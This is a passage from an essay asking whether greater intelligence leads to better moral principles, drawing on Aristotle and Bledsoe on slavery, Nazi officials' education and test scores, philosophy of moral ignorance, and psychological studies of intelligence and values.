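A more general complaint about these stories is that authors write the conclusion into the premises. Just as Sagan made his aliens kind, Yudkowsky decided in advance that no argument would persuade the Babyeaters, so their refusal doesn't show how real creatures would respond.

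Authors don't control what readers conclude from their stories. In the last part of *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), Jonathan Swift describes the Houyhnhnms, horses who live entirely by reason and have no word for lying. Their assembly debates whether to exterminate the Yahoos, the filthy humanlike animals who share their country. Some critics think Swift meant the horses as an ideal standard for human beings. Others think he was mocking the idea that reason alone could make anyone good, and they cite the debate as evidence. The text supports both readings well enough that critics have disagreed for generations.

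A story is more useful against a claim that something *must* be so. Suppose someone argues that any species able to build starships must have learned to be kind, because such projects need cooperation and cooperation needs kindness. A reader of Yudkowsky can answer that the Babyeaters cooperate by punishing anyone who spares a child. If the claim is about what "cooperation" means, a coherent description of the Babyeaters is enough to refute it. If it is about how evolution works, the species must also be one that evolution could produce, so doubts about the Babyeaters' biology matter. Even then, the person making the claim has to explain why evolution could not produce them.

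Stories can also expose assumptions readers didn't know they were making. H. G. Wells did this in *The War of the Worlds* (1898), where Martians with minds far beyond ours and no sympathy for us begin killing people to take over the Earth. Near the start, the narrator asks readers to remember, before they judge the Martians too harshly, that European settlers had waged a war of extermination against the people of Tasmania. Many of Wells's first readers presumably thought that an advanced people was entitled to the land of a less advanced one. Wells didn't prove them wrong, but any of them who condemned the Martians had to find a relevant difference between the two invasions.

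## Learned societies that defended slavery and genocide

Stories about aliens can't settle whether real intelligence is compatible with a repugnant morality, but the question is easier to answer from history. A great philosopher in Athens and a professor of mathematics in Virginia defended slavery, and men with doctorates helped to organise the murder of Europe's Jews. It is harder to work out where their thinking went wrong, and whether more intelligence would have corrected it.

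### Two learned defences of slavery

Aristotle defends slavery in the first book of the *Politics*, from the fourth century BC. He knew that some Greeks objected to it. They said that only law and force make one man a slave and another free, so slavery is unjust. He replied that some people are slaves by nature, and his argument runs roughly like this:

1. In anything made up of several parts, one part naturally rules and another obeys, as the soul rules the body. (Factual, though "naturally" already hints that the arrangement is good.)
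2. Some human beings can follow another person's reasoning but can't deliberate for themselves, and bodily work is the best they can do. (Factual.)
3. Such people are better off under a master. (Partly factual, and partly a judgement about what makes a life go well.)
4. Someone who can deliberate may own and use someone who can't. (Moral.)
5. So slavery is just when the slave is a slave by nature.

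Aristotle admitted that many slaves didn't fit his description of a natural slave, someone who can't deliberate, since armies enslaved whomever they captured. But he thought some did, and he had evidence against this in his own household. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius preserves a will in which Aristotle frees several slaves by name and says that the boys who waited on him should go free when they grow up, if they deserve it. Someone who couldn't deliberate would have little use for freedom and could hardly earn it. If Aristotle thought his slaves were capable of freedom, by his own theory he had no right to own them.

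Correcting the second premise wouldn't refute the fourth. If some people couldn't deliberate, they would need guardians, and a guardian acts for the sake of the person in his care. Aristotle says a master rules mainly in his own interest and looks after the slave's interest only incidentally, because he would lose his power if the slave died. He offers little argument that anyone is entitled to that kind of power.

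Albert Taylor Bledsoe graduated from West Point and taught mathematics at the University of Virginia. In *An Essay on Liberty and Slavery* (1856), he began with the moral premise, shared by most of his opponents, that society may restrict a person's liberty when the public good requires it. When opponents quoted the Declaration of Independence on inalienable rights, he answered that an inalienable right is one its holder can't give away, but that society can still take it, as it does when it hangs a murderer.

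Bledsoe then added a factual premise, that Black Americans were unfit for freedom and that freeing them would ruin the South. As evidence he cited the British West Indies, where plantation output had fallen steeply since emancipation in the 1830s. Output had fallen partly because many freed people in Jamaica had left the estates to grow food on their own land, but Bledsoe treated the planters' loss as the public's. His argument therefore depends on a second moral premise, that the public good may consist largely of what is good for white people. He defended this premise less carefully than the first.

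Bledsoe had plenty of evidence against the factual premise. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, published his autobiography in 1845. In an 1852 speech, Douglass pointed out that Southern states punished people for teaching slaves to read, and said he would argue about whether the slave was a man when somebody could show him similar laws about the beasts of the field. This argument is easy to follow, and Bledsoe was a mathematician who read the abolitionists closely enough to find real gaps in their reasoning. He used his ability to defend the conclusion that his neighbours already held.

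### Test scores at Nuremberg, doctorates at Wannsee

In 1945 Gustave Gilbert, an American prison psychologist, gave the 21 Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg a German adaptation of the Wechsler-Bellevue IQ test, on which the average score is 100. The results published on the website Famous Trials range from 106 for Julius Streicher, the editor of an antisemitic newspaper, to 143 for Hjalmar Schacht, the former head of the central bank. Hermann Göring scored 138. The mean was 128, and nine of the men scored 130 or more, a level that only about one person in fifty reaches.

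The scores show that men well above average in intelligence held high office in a genocidal state, and that several of them committed crimes against humanity. They don't show that intelligence makes atrocity more likely, because the Allies chose the defendants for the offices they had held, and any country's ministers, bankers and admirals would probably score well above average. The tribunal acquitted three of the 21, including Schacht, but the mean without those three is still about 127. Hitler, Himmler and Goebbels were dead and so weren't tested. American norms were also only a rough guide for Germans, some of them in their late sixties.

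Mental illness does not explain the Nazi leaders' conduct either. Scientific American's *Listening to Stories from Nazis* reports that the psychiatrist Douglas Kelley, who spent months with the prisoners, looked for a shared personality or disorder, found none, and judged them sane. He asked some of them to make up stories about pictures. Göring invented a lively tale about a farmer torn between two women. Alfred Rosenberg, the party's chief ideologist, had an IQ of 127 but produced a flat story about an acrobat, and Kelley thought him intellectually lazy and stunted in imagination. Someone who attributes moral failure to a lack of moral imagination could cite Rosenberg as evidence, but not Göring.

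On 20 January 1942, fifteen officials met at a villa on Lake Wannsee in Berlin to coordinate what they called the Final Solution. Jasch and Kreutzmüller count ten who had been to university and eight, more than half of those present, who had doctorates, in *The Participants*, a study connected with the memorial at the villa. Eight had studied law. Jasch and Kreutzmüller warn that a doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than it is now.

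The men at the Wannsee Conference didn't all see what they were doing in the same way. Some had joined the Nazi Party in the 1920s, before it had any power to offer. According to Jasch and Kreutzmüller, five others joined only out of opportunism, after the party had consolidated its power. Friedrich Wilhelm Kritzinger, a pastor's son who attended for the Reich Chancellery, said after the war that he was ashamed. A man who believes he is saving his country holds a false principle, while one who goes along for his career may know he is doing wrong. The minutes, which Eichmann drafted, record agreement without distinguishing between these motives.

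The public case for the persecution also mixed factual claims with moral ones. In a newspaper article of November 1941, Goebbels wrote that the Jews had started the war and were suffering a fate they more than deserved, so compassion was out of place. The factual claim was absurd, and a lawyer trained to weigh evidence could have seen that. The moral claims were that a whole people may be killed for what some of them have supposedly done, and that people should pity only their own nation. In his diary that December, Goebbels reported Hitler's view that Germans were there to pity the German people, not Jews. Legal training gives nobody a reason to accept that view, but it didn't stop these men from serving a government that acted on it.

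In *Hitler's Professors* (1946), quoted in a 2017 review on the World Socialist Web Site, the linguist Max Weinreich found that scholars from practically every discipline had helped the Nazi regime, and that most of them were people "of long and high standing". A history page of the University of Vienna reports that 92 of its 124 professors in 1944, or 74 per cent, were members of the Nazi Party or had applied to join. The share was 83 per cent in the medical faculty, 71 per cent in law and zero in Catholic theology. About a tenth of the general population were party members, but the comparison is unfair to professors, because they had careers to protect and the regime had by 1944 driven out many of those who would never have joined.

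### Did the great scientists see through Nazism?

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the very best minds behaved much better. He concedes that some Nazis had doctorates and professorships, but calls them mostly mediocrities who resented first-rate colleagues such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. Aaronson rejects Bostrom's orthogonality thesis in its practical form, but doesn't claim that intelligence guarantees good values. He says he believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", on which clever people with terrible goals are possible but take some effort to produce.

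Dung, who defends the orthogonality thesis, cites Aaronson's observation as evidence for the opposing view. As Dung reports it, most outstanding researchers quickly left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population.

Many of those who left had no choice. In April 1933 the regime began to dismiss civil servants of Jewish descent, including professors. The Center for Jewish History's *Between Antisemitism and Activisim* lists Albert Einstein, Max Born, Otto Frisch, Leo Szilard and Edward Teller among the eminent Jewish scholars who were fired or fled. According to a report in the Minnesota Daily, the historian Ute Deichmann found that 25 per cent of chemists and 13 per cent of biologists emigrated or lost their posts. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2012), the economist Fabian Waldinger compares the dismissals with the Allied bombing of laboratories. He finds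 that in the short run, losing a tenth of its scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as losing a tenth of its facilities.

Einstein deserves credit for opposing Nazism, but the Nazis persecuted Jews like him, so he didn't need his gift for physics to see what was wrong with them. Counting people in his position can make eminent academics seem to have had more moral insight than others when they didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone the Nazis persecuted opposed them, and so did 10 per cent of everyone else, regardless of intelligence. If 10 per cent of ordinary academics were Jewish, 19 per cent would oppose the regime. If 30 per cent of the most eminent were Jewish, 37 per cent would oppose it. The most eminent would be nearly twice as likely to oppose the regime, but only because more of them were persecuted.

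Eminent scientists who could have stayed are a fairer test, and their records are mixed. Max von Laue, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on X-rays, publicly defended Einstein in 1933 and opposed the Nazi regime throughout. Erwin Schrödinger left Berlin that year out of disgust with the regime, but in 1938, under pressure in Austria, he signed a humiliating statement of support for Hitler. Planck pleaded with Hitler on behalf of Jewish colleagues, without success, and stayed in office for years, giving the Hitler salute when ceremony required it. Hilbert had already retired when the Nazis took power.

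Other eminent scientists and mathematicians were Nazis. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, supported Hitler from the 1920s and campaigned for an "Aryan physics" without Einstein. Hoffmann and Walker (2004) note in *The German Physical Society Under National Socialism* that Einstein had clashed with antisemites and conservative physicists in Germany before 1933. Oswald Teichmüller, one of the most gifted young mathematicians of his generation, led a student boycott that drove the Jewish mathematician Edmund Landau from his lecture room. The logician Gerhard Gentzen and the zoologist Konrad Lorenz joined the party. Heisenberg, whom Aaronson treats as a leading exception, never joined. An SS newspaper attacked him as a "white Jew" for teaching relativity, but he worked on uranium for the German army.

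Aaronson is probably right that few of the greatest non-Jewish scientists were enthusiastic about Nazism. Dung makes the stronger claim that most of the outstanding researchers left and spoke out, but most of those whom the regime would have let stay kept their posts and adapted. Physicists also had a professional reason to despise the Nazis, who were attacking good physics. Intelligence helped them see that relativity is not a Jewish trick, but it wasn't enough to make them risk their jobs for a dismissed colleague, as Laue did and equally brilliant men did not.

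Aaronson also suggests that the Allies won partly because their better morals attracted better minds. This is partly true, since refugees worked on the atomic bomb. But the refugees went where they would be safe, and the Allies included Stalin's Soviet Union.

### Could they have known better?

People who read about Aristotle or the men at Wannsee usually want to know whether to blame them. Whether they were intelligent is a separate question, but the two debates overlap a good deal because both depend on what a person in a corrupt society could have known.

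The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argued in 1994 that we excuse people in such societies too readily. Many writers have held that a culture can make its members unable to know that a practice is wrong. Moody-Adams thinks the usual evidence for this shows only that people *didn't* know, and that they often chose not to, which is called affected ignorance. Free Greeks lived well on slave labour, so they had good reason not to ask whether it was wrong. She adds that the truth would have been easy to find if they hadn't chosen to avoid it. *Willful Ignorance* (2017) quotes her view that the tendency to affected ignorance is the main obstacle to moral progress in social practices.

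Benson, in *Culture and Responsibility*, agrees that affected ignorance is common but denies that it covers every case, and his main example is Aristotle. Aristotle had every incentive to leave slavery alone, yet he examined it, took note of the objections, and came out finding it *more* defensible than most Greeks did. The common view, according to Bernard Williams, was that slavery was neither just nor unjust but simply necessary. Benson thinks it at least as likely that Aristotle was unable to see the truth as that he was protecting his privileges. Slavery hides the abilities of the enslaved, and an aristocrat who never worked beside slaves would have had little chance to discover them. (Aristotle's will suggests that he had more chance than this allows.)

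Moody-Adams also argues that anyone with a language can imagine a world without slaves, because they can negate the sentence "there are slaves". Benson replies that this confuses conceiving of something with imagining it in a way that could move someone. Aristotle did conceive of a world without slaves, in which shuttles wove cloth by themselves, but he was joking about tools, and the joke gave him no idea how a real society might do without slaves.

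Benson's more difficult case is a man born into slavery who partly accepts it. He can hardly be protecting a privilege. To question slavery, he would first have to think of it as something people had made and could change, but everyone around him treated it as a fact of nature. Benson concludes that even if the man could in some sense have worked out the truth, nobody could fairly demand that he do so.

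In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, Rosen (1999) describes a Sumerian lord who buys and sells captives and splits up families when it suits him. The lord has the facts right, but nobody he knows of has ever objected to slavery in principle, and Rosen thinks it would have taken a moral genius to do so. If the lord has been as careful and reflective as anyone can reasonably expect, Rosen argues, he isn't to blame for his ignorance or for acting on it, though his actions are still wrong. Rosen compares moral truth to Fermat's last theorem, which any rational being could in principle have proved, although nobody blames Gauss or Euler for failing to.

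If the case against slavery was as hard to find in Sumer as the proof was in the eighteenth century, the lord was no more stupid for missing it than Gauss was for missing the proof. A rationalist can accept this and still say that a mind with unlimited powers of reasoning would have found both. On that view, the lord fell short of perfect reason, as everyone does.

Rosen contrasts the lord with Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves when the case against slavery was plain to see. Bledsoe is in Jefferson's position, since he had the abolitionists' books on his desk. Rosen extends his argument beyond ancient lords with the example of Bonnie, who takes a taxi from a parent standing in the rain with two small children, knowing she has no right to it. A virus has rewired her brain so that other people's claims no longer seem to matter much. She is a very good philosopher, and she finds the arguments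 from Plato to Kant unconvincing. Rosen describes her as ignorant of how much other people's interests weigh, and he sees no fault in how she became ignorant. If Rosen is right, people who knowingly do wrong are often still ignorant in a way that greater intelligence would not cure.

Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, rejects the analogy between moral and factual ignorance. If Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee because she innocently believes it is sugar, she is blameless. A slaveholder, however, knows that he is enslaving someone, and for Harman that is enough to make him blameworthy, even if he believes slavery is permissible. She suggests that people have a moral duty to believe the moral truths relevant to what they do, and that failing in this duty shows that they care too little about what matters. In her view, people can fail in it even when they think carefully.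 In response to philosophers who suppose that a ruthless businessman must have reflected too little, she describes one who worries about his methods, argues them through with his disapproving brother, and still concludes that they are fair. She thinks such people are common because ethics is hard.

Harman also claims that ordinary wrongdoers who know what they are doing often have enough evidence that it is wrong, so their beliefs to the contrary are unjustified. She says she doesn't defend this claim. If it is true, the slaveholder has made an intellectual error as well as a moral one, but a careful and able man can make such an error, just as a good mathematician can miss a flaw in a proof that he could have spotted.

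Deciding whether someone is to blame therefore doesn't settle whether his intelligence failed. If Moody-Adams is right, a slave owner is guilty because his mind works well enough to find the truth and he avoids finding it. If Rosen is right, the Sumerian lord is innocent even though his mind works equally well. Someone too confused to understand what slavery does to people may be innocent because his mind works badly.

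### Abolition and the people who protested

These writers all ask what one person could have worked out, whereas the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asks how a whole society changed its mind. Her main case in *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014) is Britain's abolition of slavery. She argues that power distorts moral thinking. People with power over others easily mistake it for a right to command, take obedience for agreement, and have little need to learn how things look to the people under them. More reflection by the same people won't reliably correct this, because they reflect with the same bias, and arguments against slavery had existed for centuries without ending it.

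Anderson attributes the correction largely to what she calls contention, in which people with no say make their claims hard to ignore by petitioning, boycotting, striking or rebelling. Britain had all of these. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published his life story in 1789 and toured the country with it. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, and many households gave up sugar. Over Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica stopped work, and the strike became a revolt. The authorities hanged hundreds, but the revolt made it very hard to keep claiming that the slaves were contented. Parliament passed the abolition act in 1833.

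The act gave £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had owned, so Parliament had learned only part of the lesson. Anderson treats what followed as an experiment in living, a practical test of a moral idea. Defenders of slavery had predicted that freed people wouldn't work. In Jamaica they worked hard, often for themselves on their own land. Anyone could have learned this by asking them, but Bledsoe relied on the export figures.

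Anderson identifies a particular bias in people who hold power over others, and her remedy is to make them listen to those others. Her argument doesn't require that protesters are always right, so it can meet the objection that successful protest proves nothing about who is right, since crowds also marched for Hitler and the Southern states seceded to protect slavery. Nazi rallies didn't apply her remedy, because the people whose testimony was missing were the people the crowds wanted to get rid of.

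Her account also suggests that a society can fail intellectually while its members reason well. Suppose a planter's son is 90 per cent sure that the slaves in his district are contented, because every adult he trusts has told him so. If he heard five independent accounts from enslaved people, each three times as likely if they are miserable as if they are contented, the odds would move from 9 to 1 in favour of contentment to 27 to 1 against it, and his confidence should drop to about 4 per cent. But Southern courts didn't let Black witnesses testify against white people, postmasters held back abolitionist pamphlets, and from 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery. The son never hears the five accounts, so he stays 90 per cent sure, even though he reasons correctly from what he has heard.

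Slaveholders wanted to keep their slaves, and silencing witnesses to slavery helped them do it. If intelligence is skill in getting what one wants, their society showed some. It failed only at finding out the truth, which its most powerful members had reason to avoid. That failure made the slave states stupid, at least about slavery, in the way that an engineering firm is stupid if it dismisses everyone who reports a fault, even if all its engineers are brilliant. But the firm also defeats its own purpose, because it wants its bridges to stand.

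The planter's son is not entirely excused either. A clever young man could notice that slaves who complain are whipped, so he can't infer anything from their silence. Seeing this takes only ordinary intelligence and the wish to ask. His case fits Anderson's account best because he is wrong about a fact. The men at Wannsee already knew what their plan would do to its victims, so they would have learned nothing new from testimony.

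### A wrong of our own

Most Athenians, Virginians and 1940s Germans thought of themselves as decent people. Most people now do too, but the philosopher Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that our own society is probably committing a serious, large-scale wrong without knowing it.

He first argues by induction from the past. Nearly every society we know of did something on a large scale that later generations found appalling, such as slavery, conquest, or the subjection of women, and its members were often as confident as we are. It would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first to get everything right.

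His second argument doesn't depend on history. A society can go wrong in many ways, such as by being mistaken about who counts morally, what harms them, what it owes to strangers or to people not yet born, and whom it may punish and how. To avoid catastrophe, it has to be right about all of these questions. Suppose there are fifteen of them, and that we have an independent 95 per cent chance of being right about each. The probability of being right about all fifteen is .95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46 per cent. A catastrophe would then be slightly more likely than not, even though we would have good reason to be confident about each question.

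The figures are only illustrative, and the chances are surely not independent. A society that has learned to listen to one excluded group may be better at listening to others, which would also weaken the induction from the past. But both arguments still hold if the figures are adjusted considerably. With fifteen questions, a society would need to be almost 99.3 per cent sure of each to reduce the risk of at least one error to 10 per cent.

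Williams assumes that we don't know what the wrong is, so he recommends putting much more effort into moral inquiry and keeping society flexible enough to change quickly once somebody finds it. Anderson's remedy would help where the victims can speak, but some possible victims can't. If factory farming is the catastrophe, for example, somebody other than the animals will have to notice it.

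## Surveys and experiments on intelligence and moral judgement

The educated defenders of slavery and genocide show that highly able people can hold repugnant principles. But historians remember those men for what they did, so their cases don't show whether able people are more or less likely than others to hold such principles. Psychologists and economists have tested the intelligence of large numbers of ordinary people and compared their scores with their values, moral reasoning and conduct. The links are mostly weak, and some run in opposite directions.

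### Two surveys that seem to disagree

*Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (Zakharin and Bates, 2025) reports that people who score higher on reasoning tests endorse moral values of every kind less strongly. Its questionnaire was based on moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgements to six kinds of intuition: care, equality, proportionality (people should get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes the paper's two studies. In the first, 802 people filled in the questionnaire, and 463 of them took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning about two weeks later. In the second, 857 people completed the questionnaire and the tests in one session, and the researchers had published their hypotheses beforehand.

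Zakharin and Bates classed care and equality as "individualizing" foundations and the other four as "binding". The coefficient between general intelligence and the binding foundations was −.24 in the first study and −.25 in the second. For the individualizing foundations, it was −.19 and −.18. If we treat −.24 as an ordinary correlation, about 42 out of 100 people with above-average intelligence would endorse the binding foundations more than the average person, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

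A larger Australian survey seems to contradict this. Anglim and Marty (2024), in *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values*, analysed 15,552 adults' answers to a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. People with higher general intelligence put more weight on self-direction, benevolence (helping others) and universalism (understanding and tolerance), and less on security, tradition and conformity. Hedrih (2024), in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, stresses that all these links were weak. The links with benevolence and universalism came entirely from crystallized intelligence (accumulated knowledge and vocabulary), not from skill with unfamiliar puzzles.

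So clever people seem to care less about others in the British results and more in the Australian ones. Much of this conflict may come from how researchers score the two questionnaires. On the British one, people rate how much they agree with statements, and agreeing always raises their score. Someone who agrees readily with everything therefore scores high on all six foundations. People who do worse on cognitive tests tend to agree more readily with survey statements in general, which could produce part of the British result without any difference in values.

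To measure people's priorities, Schwartz recommends subtracting each person's average rating from all of their answers. Suppose Anna rates both benevolence and tradition at 5, and her average across all values is about 5. Ben rates benevolence at 4 and tradition at 2, and his average is 3. On the raw ratings, Ben values both less than Anna does. After the subtraction, Anna scores about 0 on both, while Ben scores +1 on benevolence and −1 on tradition. If able people resemble Ben, both surveys could be right. The British figures fit this a little, since the drop was slightly smaller for care and equality than for the other foundations.

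The questions also differ. One of the British statements about equality is that the world would be better if everyone earned the same amount, which an economist could reject while caring about the poor as much as anyone. The Australians took their tests as part of a job application, so they had a reason to appear kind, and the most intelligent applicants may have been best at it. This can't fully explain the result, because applicants also have a reason to appear obedient, and the more able ones put less weight on conformity.

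### No answer key

*Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* reports on 7,070 Britons born in 1970. Children with higher general intelligence at ten had more liberal attitudes at thirty. They were more antiracist, more in favour of women working and more trusting of democracy, and the association was strong. They took the intelligence test twenty years before they were asked about their attitudes, so their adult politics can't have influenced their scores.

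Many readers will agree that these adults were enlightened, but that is the readers' own judgement, because a questionnaire records only what people agree with and not whether they are right. To find out whether intelligence helps people discover moral truths, researchers would need a standard for which answers are correct, and any standard they used would consist of their own moral views or somebody else's. This applies to every study of moral attitudes, however large the sample.

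The British result has at least two explanations. Bright children may recognise bad principles, or they may be quick to learn what educated people around them think. Educational qualifications accounted for part of the association, which fits the second explanation, though schooling could also help people think for themselves. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts progressive views but only after college* (2026) similarly reports that, in a group of parents, higher ability strongly predicted the rejection of traditional norms among those who had been to college, and that more years of schooling strengthened the link.

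Educated opinion in Britain in 2000 was antiracist, but in Albert Taylor Bledsoe's Virginia it favoured slavery, and a bright boy who adopted the views of the best-educated men he knew would have favoured it too. To tell the explanations apart, psychologists would need test scores from a society whose educated class shared a repugnant principle, and no such scores exist for Virginia in the 1850s. Steven Pinker has suggested that the rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century contributed to moral progress. That is possible, but schooling, wealth and the political power of excluded groups also grew over the same period.

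Many studies have found more prejudice among people with lower intelligence scores, but Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford pointed out in 2016 that most researchers had asked about a narrow set of groups. Using a national survey of 5,914 Americans that covered many more groups, they found that people with lower verbal ability were colder towards groups such as gay people and atheists, while people with higher ability were colder towards groups such as Christian fundamentalists and big business. These dislikes may not be equally bad. Somebody who thinks it is better to dislike people for what they choose to believe than for what they are can still judge the higher-ability group more favourably, but the survey can't show that this judgement is right.

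### Giving, voting and greener cars

In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2025) used government records on 1.2 million Swedes to study what people did, rather than questionnaire answers, which require no sacrifice. Sweden used to test nearly every young man's logical, verbal, spatial and technical ability when he enlisted for military service. They compared these scores with charitable giving, voting in the 2009 European Parliament election, and having a car that could run on electricity, natural gas or a biofuel.

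Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) reports that an increase of one standard deviation in cognitive ability (about 15 IQ points) was associated with a 40 per cent higher likelihood of giving to charity, a 31 per cent higher likelihood of voting and a 14 per cent higher likelihood of having such a car. These increases are relative. In their working paper, Elinder and Erixson (2023) put the rise for charity at 7.1 percentage points, which implies a change from roughly 17 men in a hundred to 24. Men with the top score were more than five times as likely to give as those with the lowest.

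Intelligent men might give more only because they had generous or prosperous parents. To test this, Elinder and Erixson compared twin brothers. If upbringing explained everything, the brother with the higher score should be no more likely to give than his twin. He was still more likely to give, by 4.7 points per standard deviation. Comparing twins reduced the figure for voting from 12.8 points to 4.8. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, reports that in the published version, which used 5,786 pairs, the link with cars was no longer statistically significant among twins. Income didn't explain the results, although education explained part of them.

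This is the best evidence that intelligence goes with better conduct, but the twin comparison doesn't rule out every other cause. The pairs include fraternal twins, who are genetically no more alike than other brothers, and one twin may have had an illness or a teacher that the other did not. The records also leave out much kindness, such as putting coins in a collecting tin or repairing a neighbour's roof. A man counted as a giver only if he made a gift of at least 200 kronor, about 20 dollars, and let the charity report it to the tax office.

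Economists call conduct prosocial if people generally encourage it and it mostly benefits others, but this isn't the same as good conduct. Voting counts as prosocial whichever party gets the vote, and German turnout was very high in July 1932, when more than a third of the voters chose the Nazis. The estate owner who sells the boy might well give regularly to a hospital, vote in every election and keep his carriage in good repair.

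Laboratory games give no clear support for a general link. In the dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger. Of the studies of such games that Elinder and Erixson cite in the working paper, four found that more intelligent players gave less, three that they gave more, and two found no difference. A clever player may notice that the stranger can't retaliate, or that the experimenter is watching. Elinder and Erixson also had survey answers from 581 of the enlisted men. Those with higher scores described themselves as more altruistic, by 0.15 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability.

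Ability may also affect people differently. In *What Childhood Leaves Behind*, an analysis of 24,140 people in Britain, the link between ability and trust in other people, which makes cooperation easier, varied with how disadvantaged their childhoods had been. An intelligent child with good reason to distrust adults might plausibly learn distrust as efficiently as a luckier child learns trust.

### Tests of moral reasoning

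Another approach is to ask how well people reason about moral questions, whatever they conclude. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked people whether a poor man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and was more interested in their reasons than their answers. He placed people who worried about prison at a low stage of moral development, those who appealed to law and order in the middle, and those who appealed to universal principles near the top. The Defining Issues Test, a multiple-choice successor, asks people to rank considerations by importance.

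Gifted teenagers generally do well on such tests, but *Intelligence and Moral Development* finds much of this research unconvincing, mainly because psychologists have often treated "gifted" as if it meant "intelligent". They recruited children whom teachers had nominated for special programmes, and didn't always check what the children were gifted at. A 2022 Spanish study of 44 pupils relied on a professional's judgement of which children had high ability and used no standard intelligence test. A 1941 paper claimed that people become more moral as they become more intelligent, but it used tests of honesty and willpower without reporting whether they were reliable.

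Some older results also suggest that experience matters as much as ability. In a 1956 study, older pupils of average intelligence did better on two parts of a moral judgement test than younger pupils of high intelligence. In 1993 Darcia Narvaez found that pupils with high academic ability tended to score higher on the Defining Issues Test, but that ability didn't consistently predict the score. Strong pupils could do well or badly, as one would expect if ability helps people understand sophisticated moral reasons but doesn't make them prefer those reasons.

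Other psychologists have argued that the Defining Issues Test mostly measures verbal ability. If they are right, its correlation with intelligence is unsurprising. Kohlberg's scoring also gives the highest marks to broadly Kantian thinking, so someone who reasons carefully but concludes that loyalty to family outweighs impartial principle loses marks for that conclusion.

*Intelligence and Moral Development* recommends the work of the moral philosopher Bernard Gert, who thought that morality consists mostly of familiar rules, such as not killing, deceiving or causing pain, with exceptions that one could defend in public. Most people with normal abilities can learn such rules. The review cites an experiment in which all the seven- and eight-year-olds thought it wrong to deceive a teacher who had told a pupil not to hurt others. When the teacher told the pupil to hurt somebody, 82 per cent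 of them approved of deceiving her. If children of that age can tell when a rule has an exception, extra intelligence may add little to moral understanding outside difficult cases.

*Individual Differences in Moral Development* (Beißert and Hasselhorn, 2016) reports a study of 129 German children aged six to eight, 67 of them from programmes for the gifted. The children took an intelligence test and were shown four picture stories, in which a child refused to share with a needy child, stole sweets, hid somebody's property or picked on someone. An interviewer asked them whether each act was all right and why, and then how they would feel if they had done it themselves. Children got the highest mark for moral motivation if they expected to feel bad because the victim would be hurt, a lower mark if they expected to feel bad because a teacher might find out, and no marks if they expected to feel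 good about the sweets.

Intelligence didn't correlate significantly with the children's moral development in any story. However, the test used only shapes and patterns, and according to the review, such reasoning is just one part of intelligence. With 129 children, the study also had only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of .15, so it can't rule out a weak link. It does make a strong link between this kind of reasoning and moral development unlikely.

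### Trolleys

Psychologists have also used trolley dilemmas, in which a person can save several lives by sacrificing one. According to the leading theory, people have a quick emotional aversion to harming someone, and slower, deliberate reasoning pushes them towards saving the greater number. More intelligent people might therefore be more willing to make the sacrifice.

In *Bright mind, moral mind?* (2019), Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues tested this in three studies with a total of 675 people. Two groups of Belgian students had twelve minutes to work on 45 logic problems, and a group of North Americans took a vocabulary test. Some participants rated how appropriate each option was in ten dilemmas. Others judged pairs of cases, such as torturing someone to stop a bomb and torturing someone to stop them vandalising a bus stop. Cases like the vandalism one separate people who weigh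 harms against benefits from people who simply don't mind doing harm.

Bostyn and colleagues found an average correlation of −.02 between intelligence and willingness to sacrifice one person to save several. They calculated that the data made the absence of a link about seven times as credible as the positive link they had expected. They also found no link between intelligence and respect for rights and duties. However, *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* cites a 2021 paper by Indrajeet Patil and others that did connect reasoning ability with sacrificing the one. Bostyn and colleagues think earlier positive findings came from people's willingness to deliberate, because researchers often used puzzles like the bat and ball, which measure willingness and ability together.

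Even a strong correlation would have been little evidence about moral failure, because philosophers disagree about the right answer to these dilemmas. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, adds that choosing to save the greater number doesn't show that someone has a utilitarian outlook, which requires equal concern for everyone's welfare, including that of distant strangers. Someone without that concern could still choose to push a man off a bridge to save more people.

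### A skin cream and a gun ban

Intelligence might improve people's principles only when they want it to. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered towards a conclusion one already wants, and Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, devised a neat test of whether skill with numbers protects people from it. They showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented experiment. In one version it concerned a skin cream:

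| Patients | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

About 75 per cent of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with about 84 per cent of those who didn't, so people in this trial were better off without it. The cream looks as if it works because the largest number is 223. For some participants, Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings, which made the opposite answer correct. Most people got the problem wrong, and those who did well on a separate numeracy test were more likely to get it right.

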